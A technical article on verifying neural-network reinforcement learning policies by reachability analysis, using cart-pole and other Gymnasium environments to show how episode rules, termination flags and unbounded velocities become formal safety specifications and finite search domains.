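# Verifying reinforcement learning policies by reachability analysis over bounded state spaces

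## What it means to verify a learned control policy

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A training program tries actions in a system, usually a simulated one, collects a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts a function to increase the total reward. This function, called the policy, maps sensor measurements to actions and is now usually a neural network. Developers judge a policy by its score over a number of episodes, which are runs from a start to an end. Even a perfect score does not rule out failure from a starting state that no episode used. Verifying the policy means proving, from its weights and a mathematical model of the system, that no starting state within stated limits leads to failure. Reachability analysis attempts this proof by computing a set that contains every state the system can enter under the policy, then checking whether the set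 contains any failure states.

### Cart-pole as a closed loop

Cart-pole is an old control problem that is now a standard exercise for reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation page for the common software version, lists four state variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. At every step, the controller must push the cart left or right with a fixed force. The episode ends in failure if the pole leans more than about 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. Otherwise, it stops after 500 steps of 0.02 seconds each, or ten seconds in total.

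Write s(t) for the four numbers at step t, π for the policy, and f for the physics, meaning the rule that turns a state and a push into the next state. Then

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t)))

In this closed loop, the policy's output changes the state, and the changed state is the policy's next input. Once training stops, π is a fixed function. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses a network with one output per action, and the policy chooses the action with the largest output. Under this policy, nothing in cart-pole is random after the start, so each starting state produces exactly one trajectory. Policies that choose actions at random, as many do during training, need a different treatment.

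Real systems are subject to errors and disturbances. Bacci and colleagues add one bounded error to the state and another to the observation, so the policy acts on slightly wrong readings. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) likewise allows the next state to be any member of a small set, with one member for each admissible disturbance. A single initial state then leads to many possible trajectories, and a proof has to cover all of them.

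### The claim to prove

The basic problem in Chen and Sankaranarayanan's *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* is to determine whether any trajectory that starts in an initial set of states I enters an unsafe set U within a time horizon T. For cart-pole, I could be the box of starting values above, U the states with a fallen pole or a runaway cart, and T the 500 steps of an episode.

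The reachable set follows from those choices. In discrete steps, and without disturbances, it grows like this:

R(0) = I

R(t+1) = all states f(s, π(s)) with s in R(t)

R(t) is the set of states the system can occupy at exactly step t. The union of R(0) through R(T) is the set of states it can occupy at any step up to the horizon T. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) makes the same distinction for continuous time. The system is safe up to T if this union contains no state in the unsafe set U.

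A proof of safety over a finite horizon doesn't cover later steps. A policy that lets the cart drift slowly to one side could be proved safe for 500 steps and still fail soon after. Proving safety at every future step is harder and usually requires an invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside. Chen and Sankaranarayanan defend finite horizons on practical grounds, arguing that in many systems failures appear early if at all, and that a model with drifting parameters may not stay valid for long.

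A policy may also be required to reach a goal. Akinwande and colleagues pair the avoid property, "never enters the unsafe set", with a reach property, under which every starting state must lead into a goal set G at some step within the horizon. The avoid property must hold at every step, while the reach property needs only one step in G, which can differ between starting states. Ordinary cart-pole is almost entirely an avoidance task, since the reward is one point for each step the pole stays up. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the record of a yearly competition between verification tools, describes a cart-pole problem with a goal. The cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second to the tenth. A pole that wobbled forever without falling would meet the avoidance requirement but not this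 one.

A policy can easily avoid unsafe states without doing its task. Bacci and colleagues give the example of a car that follows another at a distance. A controller that always brakes never hits the car in front, but it is useless because it doesn't keep following that car.

### Why test episodes cannot settle it

Suppose a policy survives all 500 steps in each of ten thousand test episodes. That is good evidence about ten thousand starting states. The initial box contains infinitely many others. (Strictly, a computer can store only finitely many, but far too many to try.)

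Even a very large number of random episodes can miss a failure. Suppose the policy fails only from one small region, 0.001 wide in each of the four variables. The initial box is 0.1 wide in each, so the region spans a hundredth of the box in each variable and fills one part in a hundred million of its volume. A hundred million random episodes would hit the region once on average, and there is about a 37% chance that they would all miss it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan mention realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations exposed no violation, although a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

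The project report *Unifying Control and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems (UnCoVerCPS)* notes that one simulated trajectory that enters the unsafe set shows a system to be unsafe, but no number of safe trajectories can show it to be safe. Similarly, one late run refutes the claim that a system always reaches its goal by a deadline, but no number of punctual runs proves it. Testing is weaker still when there is no deadline, because a run that has not yet reached the goal may reach it later.

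Falsification is the search for a starting state from which the policy fails. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) observes that it differs from verification by only a single negation but is easier, since the search need not be exhaustive and requires fewer assumptions about the system. It is sensible to try falsification first, but if it finds no failure, one may still exist among the starting states it did not check.

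### Computing a set that is too large

For most systems of interest, nobody can compute R(t) exactly. In cart-pole, the policy pushes left from some states and right from others, so each step can split the current set in two. After t steps there may be as many as 2^t pieces, one for each possible sequence of pushes, and the sines and cosines in the physics make every piece curved. Althoff and colleagues note that for many types of system, no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state, though some cases become decidable over a finite horizon.

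So verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set, such as a box, that provably contains R(t) and may contain more. If this larger set does not intersect U, neither does R(t), so the proof of safety holds despite the imprecision.

If the larger set touches U, it does not follow that the policy is unsafe. Suppose that at some step, in every real run, a pole that leans right is already swinging back to the left, and a pole that leans left is swinging back to the right. These states lie along a falling diagonal when angle is plotted on one axis and angular velocity on the other. The smallest upright box around the diagonal also has a corner in which the pole leans right and swings further right. No real run produces that state, but the calculation includes it because it is in the box, and a few steps later the calculated pole falls over. This apparent failure is called a spurious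 counterexample, and it comes from the shape of the box.

An over-approximation of the reachable set can prove failure only if, at some step, it lies entirely inside the unsafe set U. The true reachable set then lies inside U too, so every initial state leads to failure. Otherwise, proving failure requires an under-approximation, which contains only states the system can actually reach. The smallest useful example is a single real trajectory that enters U.

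The chapter *Safety and Reachability Verification* counts a requirement to reach a goal as proved when the over-approximation lies entirely inside the target set, since a partial overlap might consist only of states the system never visits. Checking one step at a time is stricter than the requirement, because it requires the trajectories from every starting state to be in the target set at the same step, while a policy can meet the requirement even if they arrive at different times.

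### Safe, unsafe or unknown

A verification attempt can therefore end in three ways. The answer is "safe" when the over-approximation does not intersect the unsafe set U at any step up to the horizon. It is "unsafe" when someone has found a real trajectory from a starting state in I into U. Otherwise it is "unknown".

Confirming that a violation is real can take extra work. Sasaki and colleagues report results as verified, falsified or unknown. The systems in their competition move in continuous time, so an ordinary simulation is only approximate, and some of the entrants recompute a suspicious run with guaranteed error bounds before they count it as a violation. Cart-pole is easier to check because its physics is defined as a step-by-step update, so replaying the run through that update leaves the computer's rounding as the only source of error.

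An "unknown" verdict means that the calculation was inconclusive, not that the policy is unsafe. The procedure that Bacci and colleagues describe stops with this verdict as soon as its over-approximation includes a bad state, whether or not the policy could ever reach that state, so both safe and unsafe policies can receive it. The procedure may also never finish.

The three answers need not apply to the initial set as a whole. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the verifier divides the initial set into small cells and gives a separate answer for each. One confirmed failure marks an entire cell as unsafe, including any safe states in it. This rule is deliberately strict, to keep any state whose safety is in doubt out of the verified region.

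### One decision or the whole loop

Much of the work called policy verification examines only single outputs of the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field into these step-wise methods and multi-step methods, which follow the policy and its environment together over time. Other authors call the two groups open-loop and closed-loop.

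Step-wise verification checks whether any input in a set X produces an output in a set Y of unacceptable outputs. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the policy must never choose "forward" for any sensor readings close to that situation. This check needs no model of the robot's motion, so standard neural network verifiers can perform it. Step-wise verification is the more mature branch, and only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step.

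Over-approximation also complicates the definition of a violation. Marzari and colleagues give two formal definitions. Under the first, a single bad input in X is enough. The second uses bounds on the outputs and counts a violation when the entire bounded set lies in Y. A network with one bad input among many good ones violates the first definition but not the second. The second is best treated as a sufficient condition for a violation, with partial overlap counted as unknown.

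For control, the larger difficulty is that good single decisions do not guarantee a safe run. A policy can obey the rule "if the pole leans right and is falling right, push right" everywhere and catch the pole every time, yet move a little further right with each catch until the cart runs out of track. Conversely, a policy may break the rule once, recover over the next few steps, and never drop the pole. Marzari and colleagues point out more generally that a policy that is robust at every time step can still violate safety as errors compound over a long horizon.

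Multi-step verification addresses the question that matters for cart-pole, but it requires a model of f and much more computation. The survey also claims that it lacks standard benchmarks. That seems slightly overstated, since the ARCH-COMP26 report includes twelve shared closed-loop problems, though several of the controllers in them were trained by imitating another controller rather than by reinforcement learning.

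A closed-loop proof uses both kinds of check, because following a set of states forward requires knowing which actions the policy can output anywhere in that set. The user first specifies the initial set, the unsafe set and the horizon, which for cart-pole means turning the rules for ending an episode into sets of states. The user then bounds the states, since the cart-pole documentation gives both velocities an infinite range and a computer cannot divide an infinite range into finitely many small boxes. The verifier bounds the policy's actions over each part of the resulting finite region, then uses the states and actions together to compute the reachable sets. A "safe" result holds only for the starting states, horizon and physics model used in the proof.

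## Turning episode endings and state bounds into a specification

People who train a policy seldom write down an initial set, an unsafe set or a horizon. They choose an environment, a simulated task with rules for starting and ending episodes, and whoever verifies the policy has to extract the specification from those rules. This takes care because the rules are designed for training, and several of their numbers are unrelated to safety. The common version of cart-pole comes from Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's successor to OpenAI's Gym library, and its documentation and code show what to look for.

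### The limits in cart-pole

For the current version, CartPole-v1, the Farama Foundation gives three sets of limits on the state variables, plus a time limit of 500 steps.

| | Cart position | Cart velocity | Pole angle | Pole angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared observation range | ±4.8 | infinite | about ±24° | infinite |
| Failure ends the episode | beyond ±2.4 | no limit | beyond ±12° | no limit |
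| Starting values | ±0.05 | ±0.05 | ±0.05 rad (2.9°) | ±0.05 rad/s |

The observation range is the easiest to misuse because it comes first on the page and looks like the range of possible states. According to a note below it, it does not describe the states of a running episode. For example, it includes a cart position of 3.5, by which point the episode has already ended.

The angle range is twice the termination limit so that a failing observation still falls within bounds, according to a comment in a copy of Gym's cart-pole file hosted by the University of Leoben. This copy is altered so that the policy can choose the strength of each push. At each step, the program computes the new state, tests whether the position or angle has passed its limit, and returns the new state with the result of the test. The last observation of a failed episode therefore always lies past a termination limit,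 and it would fall outside the declared range if that range stopped at 2.4 for position and 12 degrees for angle.

Nothing physical happens at the doubled limits of 4.8 metres and 24 degrees, and they leave far more room than is needed for one step. A step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a cart still within 2.4 metres could pass 4.8 metres on the next step only if it moved faster than 120 metres per second. A pole within 12 degrees would have to turn faster than about 10.5 radians per second to pass 24 degrees.

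The velocity ranges are even less informative, because they are not estimates of how fast the cart can go. The Leoben copy sets them to the largest number a 32-bit floating-point variable can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the current documentation gives infinity.

The code computes the angle limit as 12 × 2π/360, which is 0.20944 radians, while the documentation rounds it to 0.2095. A specification that used the rounded figure would count a pole at 0.20947 radians as safe, although the program ends the episode there. The gap is only about 0.003 degrees, but a proof is supposed to have no exceptions, so the limit of a safe region should always be rounded inward.

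### Why an episode ended

Until version 0.26, Gym reported the end of an episode with a single flag, `done`. Since then, it has returned two, `terminated` and `truncated`. In a post about the change, the Farama Foundation explains that termination means the environment reached a final state that is part of the task, while truncation means the episode stopped for a reason outside the task, usually a time limit.

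The reason for the split lies in how policies learn. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action, meaning the total reward that will follow it, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for every step of delay. They correct the estimate Q for an action by comparing it with a target, which they build from the reward r and the estimates for the next state s′:

if the task has terminated: target = r

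otherwise: target = r + γ × (the largest Q(s′, a) over all actions a)

After a fall there is no more reward, so the second term disappears. When the time limit stops the episode, the pole is still up and reward would have continued, so the term has to stay. With γ = 0.99 and one point per step, the discounted reward for a pole that never falls is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100 points. A program that treats the time limit as a fall gives the 500th step a target of 1 instead of 100, although the pole may be in the same position as at step 50. The mistake was common. In July 2022 the Foundation checked the four tutorials that Google ranked highest for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a widely used learning algorithm), and only one handled the difference correctly.

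The two flags therefore concern future reward, not safety, and neither one identifies failure. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* applies `terminated` both to completing a task and to failing it. The post on the two flags adds that a time limit built into the task counts as termination, because running out of time is then part of the task. It also says that a robot stepping out of a boundary may count as truncation when the boundary is a physical restriction rather than part of the task. Older Gym documentation likewise allows `truncated` to indicate that the agent has physically gone out of bounds. A robot that drives off the edge of its test area could thus end its episode with `terminated` false and `truncated` true, the same flags as a robot that worked perfectly until it reached a time limit outside the task. An unsafe set built from `terminated` alone would omit the edge.

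Gymnasium treats cart-pole's position limit as termination, though it could arguably count as truncation. According to the documentation, the limit of 2.4 is where the centre of the cart reaches the edge of the display, which sounds more like a restriction of the drawing than part of balancing a pole.

Gymnasium adds the 500-step limit through a wrapper called TimeLimit, which its `make` function puts around the environment. Google (2020) notes this in a comment in its own version of the cart-pole file. The cart-pole program itself doesn't contain the limit, and the step function in the Leoben copy always returns false for truncation. A user who creates the environment directly from its class therefore gets episodes that end only when the pole falls or the cart goes out of bounds.

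The score cannot replace the flags, because cart-pole gives one point per step, including the step on which the pole falls. An episode that fails exactly at step 500 therefore scores the same maximum of 500 points as one that never fails. An optional setting removes this ambiguity by giving 0 for ordinary steps and −1 for the failing step. The documentation's reward threshold for version 1, 475 points, is looser still, since a policy can average exactly 475 while dropping the pole after 250 steps in one episode out of ten.

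### Limits in other environments

In cart-pole, the physics would let the cart roll past 2.4, and only the rules of the episode stop it there. Other environments build limits into the physics. Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* describes a car in a valley that has to rock back and forth to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. After computing each new velocity, the program clips it, replacing any value beyond ±0.07 with the nearest permitted value, so the car cannot exceed that speed under any policy.

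A verifier can assume that every future state stays within a clipped range. It cannot assume the same of a termination limit, because it has to prove that the policy keeps the system inside that limit. The declared observation range can serve as neither an assumption nor a property to prove until someone has checked how the program enforces it.

Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* describes a hinged rod that a motor must swing upright, and the foundation's *Acrobot* describes a chain of two links with a motor at the joint between them. The foundation's *Walker2D* describes a two-legged robot that must walk forward without falling in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

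| Environment | Limited by the dynamics | Ends the episode by termination | Unbounded in the documentation | Time limit (steps) | Starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | position −1.2 to 0.6, velocity ±0.07 | success: position 0.5 or more | nothing | 200 | position −0.6 to −0.4, velocity 0 |
| Pendulum | angular velocity ±8 (implied) | nothing | nothing | 200 | any angle, angular velocity ±1 |
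| Acrobot | angular velocities ±4π and ±9π | success: free end above a target height | nothing | 500 | ±0.1 in both angles and both velocities |
| Walker2D | no limit listed | failure: torso height outside 0.8 to 2.0, or torso angle outside ±1 rad | all 17 observations | 1,000 | within 0.005 of a standing pose in every variable |

The lowest possible reward in Pendulum's documentation is calculated with 8 as the highest speed. That figure would be wrong if the rod could turn faster, so the dynamics presumably enforce the limit, though the documentation doesn't say so directly. The angles in Pendulum and Acrobot need no limit because they repeat after a full turn, and the policy receives their sines and cosines.

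Walker2D clips the velocities in the policy's observations to ±10, but the simulator keeps the true velocities, which can be larger. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* describes a related one-legged robot whose episodes end in failure when a velocity, before clipping, leaves the range from −100 to 100. A joint turning at 150 radians per second therefore ends the episode, but the policy receives a value of 10, the same as for a joint turning at 11. An unsafe set defined over Hopper's observations can't distinguish these two cases, so it has to be defined over the simulator's state.

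### From rules to sets

For cart-pole, write x for the cart's position and θ for the pole's angle. The rules then give

I = all states with each of the four variables between −0.05 and 0.05

U = all states with |x| > 2.4 or |θ| > 12°

T = 500 steps, for the time being

The initial set I comes from the reset rule, which draws each variable uniformly at random. The verifier discards the probabilities and keeps the range, because a proof has to cover every possible starting state. The unsafe set U places no condition on the velocities, so a fast-moving cart counts as safe as long as it is still on the track and the pole is up. If that speed makes a fall inevitable, the reachability calculation should show the fall a few steps later.

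*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) calls such states irrecoverable, meaning that every possible sequence of actions from them leads to an unsafe state. It distinguishes them from unsafe states, which a person specifies, and from states where some policy can stay safe forever. Its example of an irrecoverable state is a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle even under full braking. The person writing the specification doesn't have to find these states, because they follow from the unsafe set U and the physics. Adding them to U by guesswork risks ruling out states that a good policy could handle.

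When termination means success, the final states form the goal set instead. Mountain Car's goal set is every state with a position of at least 0.5. Its documentation gives no failure condition, and hitting the left wall only sets the velocity to zero. The natural claim to prove is that the car reaches the goal from every starting position. The starting velocity is always zero, so the initial set is a line segment rather than a box. The car does not have to stay at the goal, because the episode ends when it arrives. The competition version of cart-pole that Sasaki and colleagues describe requires more, since the pole and cart must remain near zero for two seconds.

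Pendulum provides even less basis for a specification because its episodes end only at the time limit. The reward is highest when the rod is upright and motionless with no torque applied, which suggests a goal set around that state. The environment doesn't define a tolerance, so the user has to choose one and decide whether the rod must stay within it.

For Walker2D, the unsafe set consists of the torso heights and angles that the documentation defines as unhealthy. Users can turn off termination for an unhealthy robot, for example to let it practise getting up. This lets an episode continue after a fall but doesn't make falling acceptable, so the unsafe set should stay the same unless the user's idea of failure has also changed.

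Starting ranges can change too. Cart-pole's reset function accepts new bounds, and the documentation shows an example with ±0.1. That doubles the width of the initial box in each of four variables, so a proof for the default ±0.05 covers only one sixteenth of its volume. Tan and colleagues widened the range of starting states when training most of their cart-pole networks so that the networks would learn from more of the state space. The right range for the specification depends on where the finished controller will start, which may differ from both the default and the training range.

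### Choosing the horizon

The Foundation's post on the two flags gives three practical reasons for time limits: the limits stop an agent from wandering in circles forever, make episodes easier to process in batches, and give training more varied experience. None of these reasons justifies ignoring whether the pole falls after ten seconds.

The observation normally contains no clock, so the policy has no information about the limit either. The policy and the physics are the same at step 501 as at step 1. A controller that has to balance a pole for an hour needs a guarantee for 180,000 steps. For that purpose, the limit of 500 is only a training convenience, and version 0 of cart-pole stopped after 200 steps.

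If a task really lasts a fixed time, the time limit is the right horizon because the deadline is part of the policy's objective. The Foundation recommends adding the remaining time to the observation in such tasks, and Gymnasium provides a wrapper that supplies the current step number. The step count then becomes another state variable, which starts at zero in every initial state and rises by one each step. A proof has to track the count because the policy may behave differently near the end.

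Mountain Car is a less clear case. If a user needs the car to arrive within a certain time, that time should be the deadline in the reach property. The 200-step limit also seems sensible, since the car should reach the flag as quickly as possible, but Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous*, which covers the version where the policy chooses how strongly to accelerate, gives a limit of 999 steps and a goal position of 0.45.

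### The unsafe set is a choice

Tan and colleagues adopt cart-pole's default termination limits as their unsafe set. They include the limits themselves, writing |x| ≥ 2.4, whereas the program ends the episode only beyond 2.4. The difference is harmless, because a system that never reaches 2.4 never passes it. In general, a proof that the loop avoids an unsafe set also proves that it avoids any subset of that set, but not that it avoids a larger set.

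Two papers could both report that a cart-pole policy is "safe" and mean different things. If the real track extends only one metre to each side, the user has to require |x| ≤ 1. A proof of that claim, with the same limit on the angle, would also cover the default limits. Another user with a very long track might drop the position limit and keep only the angle limit. That claim is weaker, and a policy could satisfy it while the cart keeps rolling away. The calculation still has to include the position, because the policy receives it as an input.

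Software implementations also set different limits. Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* describes a MuJoCo version that ends an episode when the pole leans more than 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees. It lists no limit on the cart's position and allows 1,000 steps. In appliedAI Institute's *Source code for training_classical_control.inverted_pendulum*, which derives from Gymnasium's cart-pole, the default limits are 3 for the position and 24 degrees for the angle. A pole leaning at 20 degrees therefore counts as a failure in Gymnasium's cart-pole but not in appliedAI's version. The physical constants also differ, so a result for one version wouldn't apply to another even if the limits were the same.

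### Errors in published limits

Some of the variation is accidental. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for learning policies as decision trees, which people can inspect and verify more easily than neural networks. An appendix lists a range of ±41.8 for cart-pole's pole angle and ends an episode when the pole is more than 15 degrees from vertical, but neither figure matches the environment.

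The first error probably began with a misplaced decimal point. The observation range is 0.418 radians, or 24 degrees, but an old revision of OpenAI's *CartPole v0* gives it as ±41.8 degrees and the termination limit as ±20.9 degrees. These are the correct values in radians, 0.418 and 0.209, multiplied by a hundred and labelled as degrees. The page's edit history shows that an editor corrected the termination angle first, citing the code, and that a later edit corrected the angle range. Copies made between the two edits have spread. Scientific Python's tutorial *02 RL 1 CartPole* still combines the wrong range of 41.8 degrees with the correct limit of 12 degrees.

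According to its documentation, Wolfram's *SimulatedCartPole* also ends an episode at 15 degrees and is identical to CartPole-v1. These statements can't both be true, because CartPole-v1 ends an episode at 12 degrees.

The mistake probably didn't affect Topin and colleagues' results, because they measured scores by running the environment, which applies its own limits. It would matter in a verification. A policy proven never to let the pole lean more than 15 degrees could still let it lean 13 degrees and fail, because a lean of 13 degrees ends the episode in the actual environment.

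In the same appendix, Topin and colleagues treat the position as lying within ±2 and the angle within ±0.14 radians (about 8 degrees) for their learning method. They chose these bounds to scale the inputs, and wider bounds had produced deeper trees. A running episode can go beyond them, so using them as the limits of the state space in verification would leave out states the cart can reach.

Official documentation also contains errors. An earlier version of the Farama Foundation's Walker2D page, since corrected, gave the wrong position for the torso angle in the list of observations. With the default settings, a reader who followed it would have put the one-radian limit on a thigh joint instead of the torso. The current Mountain Car and Pendulum pages seem to have each other's examples of how to change the starting range. The example on the Mountain Car page uses default values of π and 1,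 which fit Pendulum's starting angles and velocities. In the example on the Pendulum page, the printed starting state has an angle of about 1.15 radians and an angular velocity of about −0.89. Both values are outside the requested range of −0.7 to 0.5 but within the environment's normal ranges, so the request apparently had no effect. Someone who copied that example to test a policy on a different initial set would probably be testing the usual starting states again.

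The code of the version that will run is the dependable source for a limit, and a short experiment can confirm the value. For cart-pole, the experiment starts with the pole at 13 degrees, the cart centred and both velocities at zero, and runs for one step. The program updates the angle using the old angular velocity, so the pole is still at 13 degrees when the program checks for failure. The `terminated` flag is then true if the limit is 12 degrees and false if it is 15.

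## Replacing unbounded states with a finite search domain

The rules of cart-pole limit the cart's position and the pole's angle, but not the speed of either. A verifier that examines the state space region by region needs a finite range for all four variables, so the two speeds need limits too. Some ways of setting these limits invalidate the proof.

### What an infinite range does to the calculation

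One version of the Farama Foundation's cart-pole page lists a nominally finite velocity range of ±3.4 × 10^38. Dividing that range into cells 0.1 m/s wide would produce about 7 × 10^39 intervals for this variable alone. With 100 equal cells, each would be about 7 × 10^36 m/s wide, and every velocity the cart can have would fall into the two cells next to zero.

Treating the whole range as a single interval doesn't help either. The program computes the cart's next position as x + 0.02v, where x is its current position and v is its velocity. If v can be any number, so can the next position. The computed set then overlaps the unsafe set after one step, whatever the policy does.

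The network has the same problem. Suppose a neuron adds 0.5v to other terms that lie between −1 and 1. With v within ±10, the sum lies between −6 and 6, but with v unbounded it could be anything. Many verifiers then approximate the neuron's ReLU function, which replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, by straight lines. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the upper line

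y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where z is the neuron's input, y its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values z can take. Without finite l and u there is no such line, so this kind of calculation can't rule out either push.

Some methods can leave the state space unbounded because they don't search a fixed region. Bacci and Parker allow states to take any real values, but they start from a bounded set of states and follow it forward for a fixed number of steps, seven in their cart-pole experiment, so the set stays bounded. Methods that divide the state space in advance need a finite search domain.

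### The 162 boxes of early cart-pole learning

The Gymnasium environment follows the version of the task in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983). Their learning program divided the state space into 162 boxes. Selfridge, Sutton and Barto, in *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, used the same learning system and credited this way of dividing the variables to a 1968 paper by Michie and Chambers. *Q-learning with Look-up Table and Recurrent Neural Networks as a Controller* lists thresholds for a division of this size:

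| Variable | Thresholds | Number of ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Cart position | −0.8 and 0.8 m | 3 |
| Cart velocity | −0.5 and 0.5 m/s | 3 |
| Pole angle | −6, −1, 0, 1 and 6 degrees | 6 |
| Pole angular velocity | −50 and 50 degrees/s | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 162. The termination rules bound the outer ranges for position and angle, but the outer ranges for the velocities have no limit. For example, the fastest cart range is "more than 0.5".

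Dividing the states into boxes is good enough for learning, because the system is always in exactly one box and the program only has to learn which way to push in each. A cart moving at 3 m/s gets the same push as one moving at 9 m/s. In experiments by Selfridge and colleagues, it typically took about 70 trials before the pole stayed up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes.

The boxes are useless for computing successors, however. If a box has the cart in the middle third of the track and moving right at more than 0.5 m/s, then one step later the cart could be anywhere to the right of −0.79 m, including far beyond the end of the track. Only 18 of the 162 boxes have both velocities in their middle ranges. The other 144 all contain, in principle, states so fast that the cart or the pole passes its limit in one step. The 18 can lead to these boxes, because a push to the right adds nearly 0.2 m/s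 to the cart's velocity. This moves a cart travelling right at 0.45 m/s into an open-ended box, and a push to the left does the same to a cart travelling left at that speed. So every box appears to lead to failure within two steps under any policy.

With finite limits on the outer ranges, the boxes are still very coarse, but they no longer produce a failure automatically. For example, if the cart can't exceed 10 m/s, it can't get from the middle third past 1.0 m in one step.

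### Limits that the dynamics already enforce

The easiest limits to use are those built into the state update, such as Mountain Car's clip on the car's speed, because the verifier can take them as its search domain without further justification. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) demonstrates its method on Mountain Car and an aircraft collision avoidance problem, and states that the method gives guarantees "given a bounded dynamic model".

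The equations that the verifier uses have to include the clip, though. *Improved Exploring Starts by Kernel Density Estimation-Based State-Space Coverage Acceleration* (Schenke and Wallscheid, 2021) gives the usual ±0.07 velocity range for Mountain Car, but its printed velocity update has no clip apart from the wall on the left. Under those equations, a car that starts at rest at position 0.45 and accelerates left all the way down reaches a speed of about 0.08. The code may well contain the clip, but someone who verified the printed equations and assumed the printed range would leave out states that the equations produce.

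### Deriving velocity limits for cart-pole

Cart-pole's physics and termination rules together limit the speeds of both the cart and the pole, even though the environment does not clip them. The cart can gain speed only on its 4.8-metre track, and the pole only within 12 degrees of vertical, a total range of 24 degrees.

How much speed they gain depends on their accelerations. The equations in Fehu's *cartpole.ml*, a version of cart-pole in the programming language OCaml, match Gymnasium's. They use a cart of 1 kg, a pole of 0.1 kg and a push F of +10 or −10 newtons. With θ for the pole's angle and ω for its angular velocity, they are

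b = (F + 0.05 ω² sin θ) / 1.1

pole's angular acceleration: α = (9.8 sin θ − b cos θ) / (0.5 × (4/3 − 0.1 cos² θ / 1.1))

cart's acceleration: a = b − 0.05 α cos θ / 1.1

For an upright, motionless pole, these give accelerations of 9.76 m/s² for the cart and 14.6 rad/s² for the pole. Both accelerations are largest, at 9.87 m/s² and 17.5 rad/s², when the pole leans 12 degrees to one side and the push is toward the other, so that the cart moves out from under the pole.

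**The cart.** An object that starts from rest and accelerates at no more than a over a distance d reaches a speed v with v² ≤ 2ad. A cart that is moving fast to the right must either have started out to the right or turned round somewhere on the track. The worst case is a turn at the far left edge, which leaves the full 4.8 metres:

v² ≤ 2 × 9.87 × 4.8 = 94.8, so v ≤ 9.73 m/s

That formula is for continuous motion. The program moves in steps of 0.02 seconds and updates the position with the old velocity, so an accelerating cart covers slightly less ground than it would in reality and has time to gain a little more speed. The corrected condition is

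v² ≤ 2ad + 0.02av

which gives v ≤ 9.83 m/s. A range of ±10 m/s therefore contains every state of a running episode. On the step that takes the cart off the track, it can gain another 0.2 m/s and slightly exceed 10, so the verifier should test for failure before it tests whether the state is inside the domain.

The pole can travel 24 degrees, or 0.419 radians. The continuous formula gives ω² ≤ 2 × 17.5 × 0.419, so ω is at most about 3.8 rad/s, and the step correction raises this limit to 4.01. A range of ±4 is therefore just too small for the argument to work, and ±4.1 is a safer choice. The true maximum is somewhat lower because the pole can't accelerate at 17.5 rad/s² all the way. When it leans 12 degrees to the left, it accelerates to the right at only about 11 rad/s².

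Both accelerations depend on ω, so the derivation of the velocity limits risks being circular. The cart's acceleration bound of 9.87 holds as long as the pole turns no faster than about 5.3 rad/s, and the pole's bound of 17.5 holds well beyond that speed. The pole starts slowly and gains at most 0.35 rad/s per step, so it can't go from 4.01 to above 5.3 rad/s without first passing through speeds that the derivation has already excluded. The pole's velocity limit therefore holds at every step of a running episode, and the cart's limit follows from it. Neither acceleration depends on the cart's velocity, so the pole's limit doesn't depend on the cart's.

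The derivation assumes a start near rest. Cart-pole's default starting speeds, at most 0.05, are too small to affect the result. If the initial set included a cart at the left edge already moving right at 5 m/s, the continuous formula would become v² ≤ 25 + 94.8, and the cart could reach 10.9 m/s. Widening the initial set therefore requires redoing the calculation.

For short horizons, the cart's acceleration sets a tighter limit on its speed. The cart gains less than 0.2 m/s per step, so seven steps after a default start it can't be moving faster than about 1.4 m/s. The length of the track becomes the stricter limit after about 50 steps.

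The derivation also bounds the states more tightly than a box does. A cart near the left edge can't be moving right at 9 m/s, because it hasn't had room to accelerate. Applying v² ≤ 2ad at each position, instead of only at the end of the track, removes a third of the cart's rectangle of positions and velocities. The same argument removes a third of the pole's rectangle, which leaves four ninths of the four-dimensional box.

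All of this depends on the forces being bounded. Adding a bounded disturbance only requires larger values for a and α. *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi and Soudjani, 2020) instead adds normally distributed noise to the pole's angular velocity at every step. This noise has no largest value, so no finite range is certain to contain the next state.

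### An assumed box and its exits

If a robot is too complicated for anyone to derive limits on its states by hand, the user can assume a box and have the verifier check whether the closed loop ever leaves it. At each step, the verifier computes the successors of the current states and records an exit if any lie outside the box.

If the calculation finds no exits up to the horizon, it has proved that the box contains every state the loop can enter, so the assumption is no longer needed. The box can be much smaller than the derived one. For example, a good cart-pole policy probably never moves the cart at close to 10 m/s, and a range of ±2 m/s might be enough.

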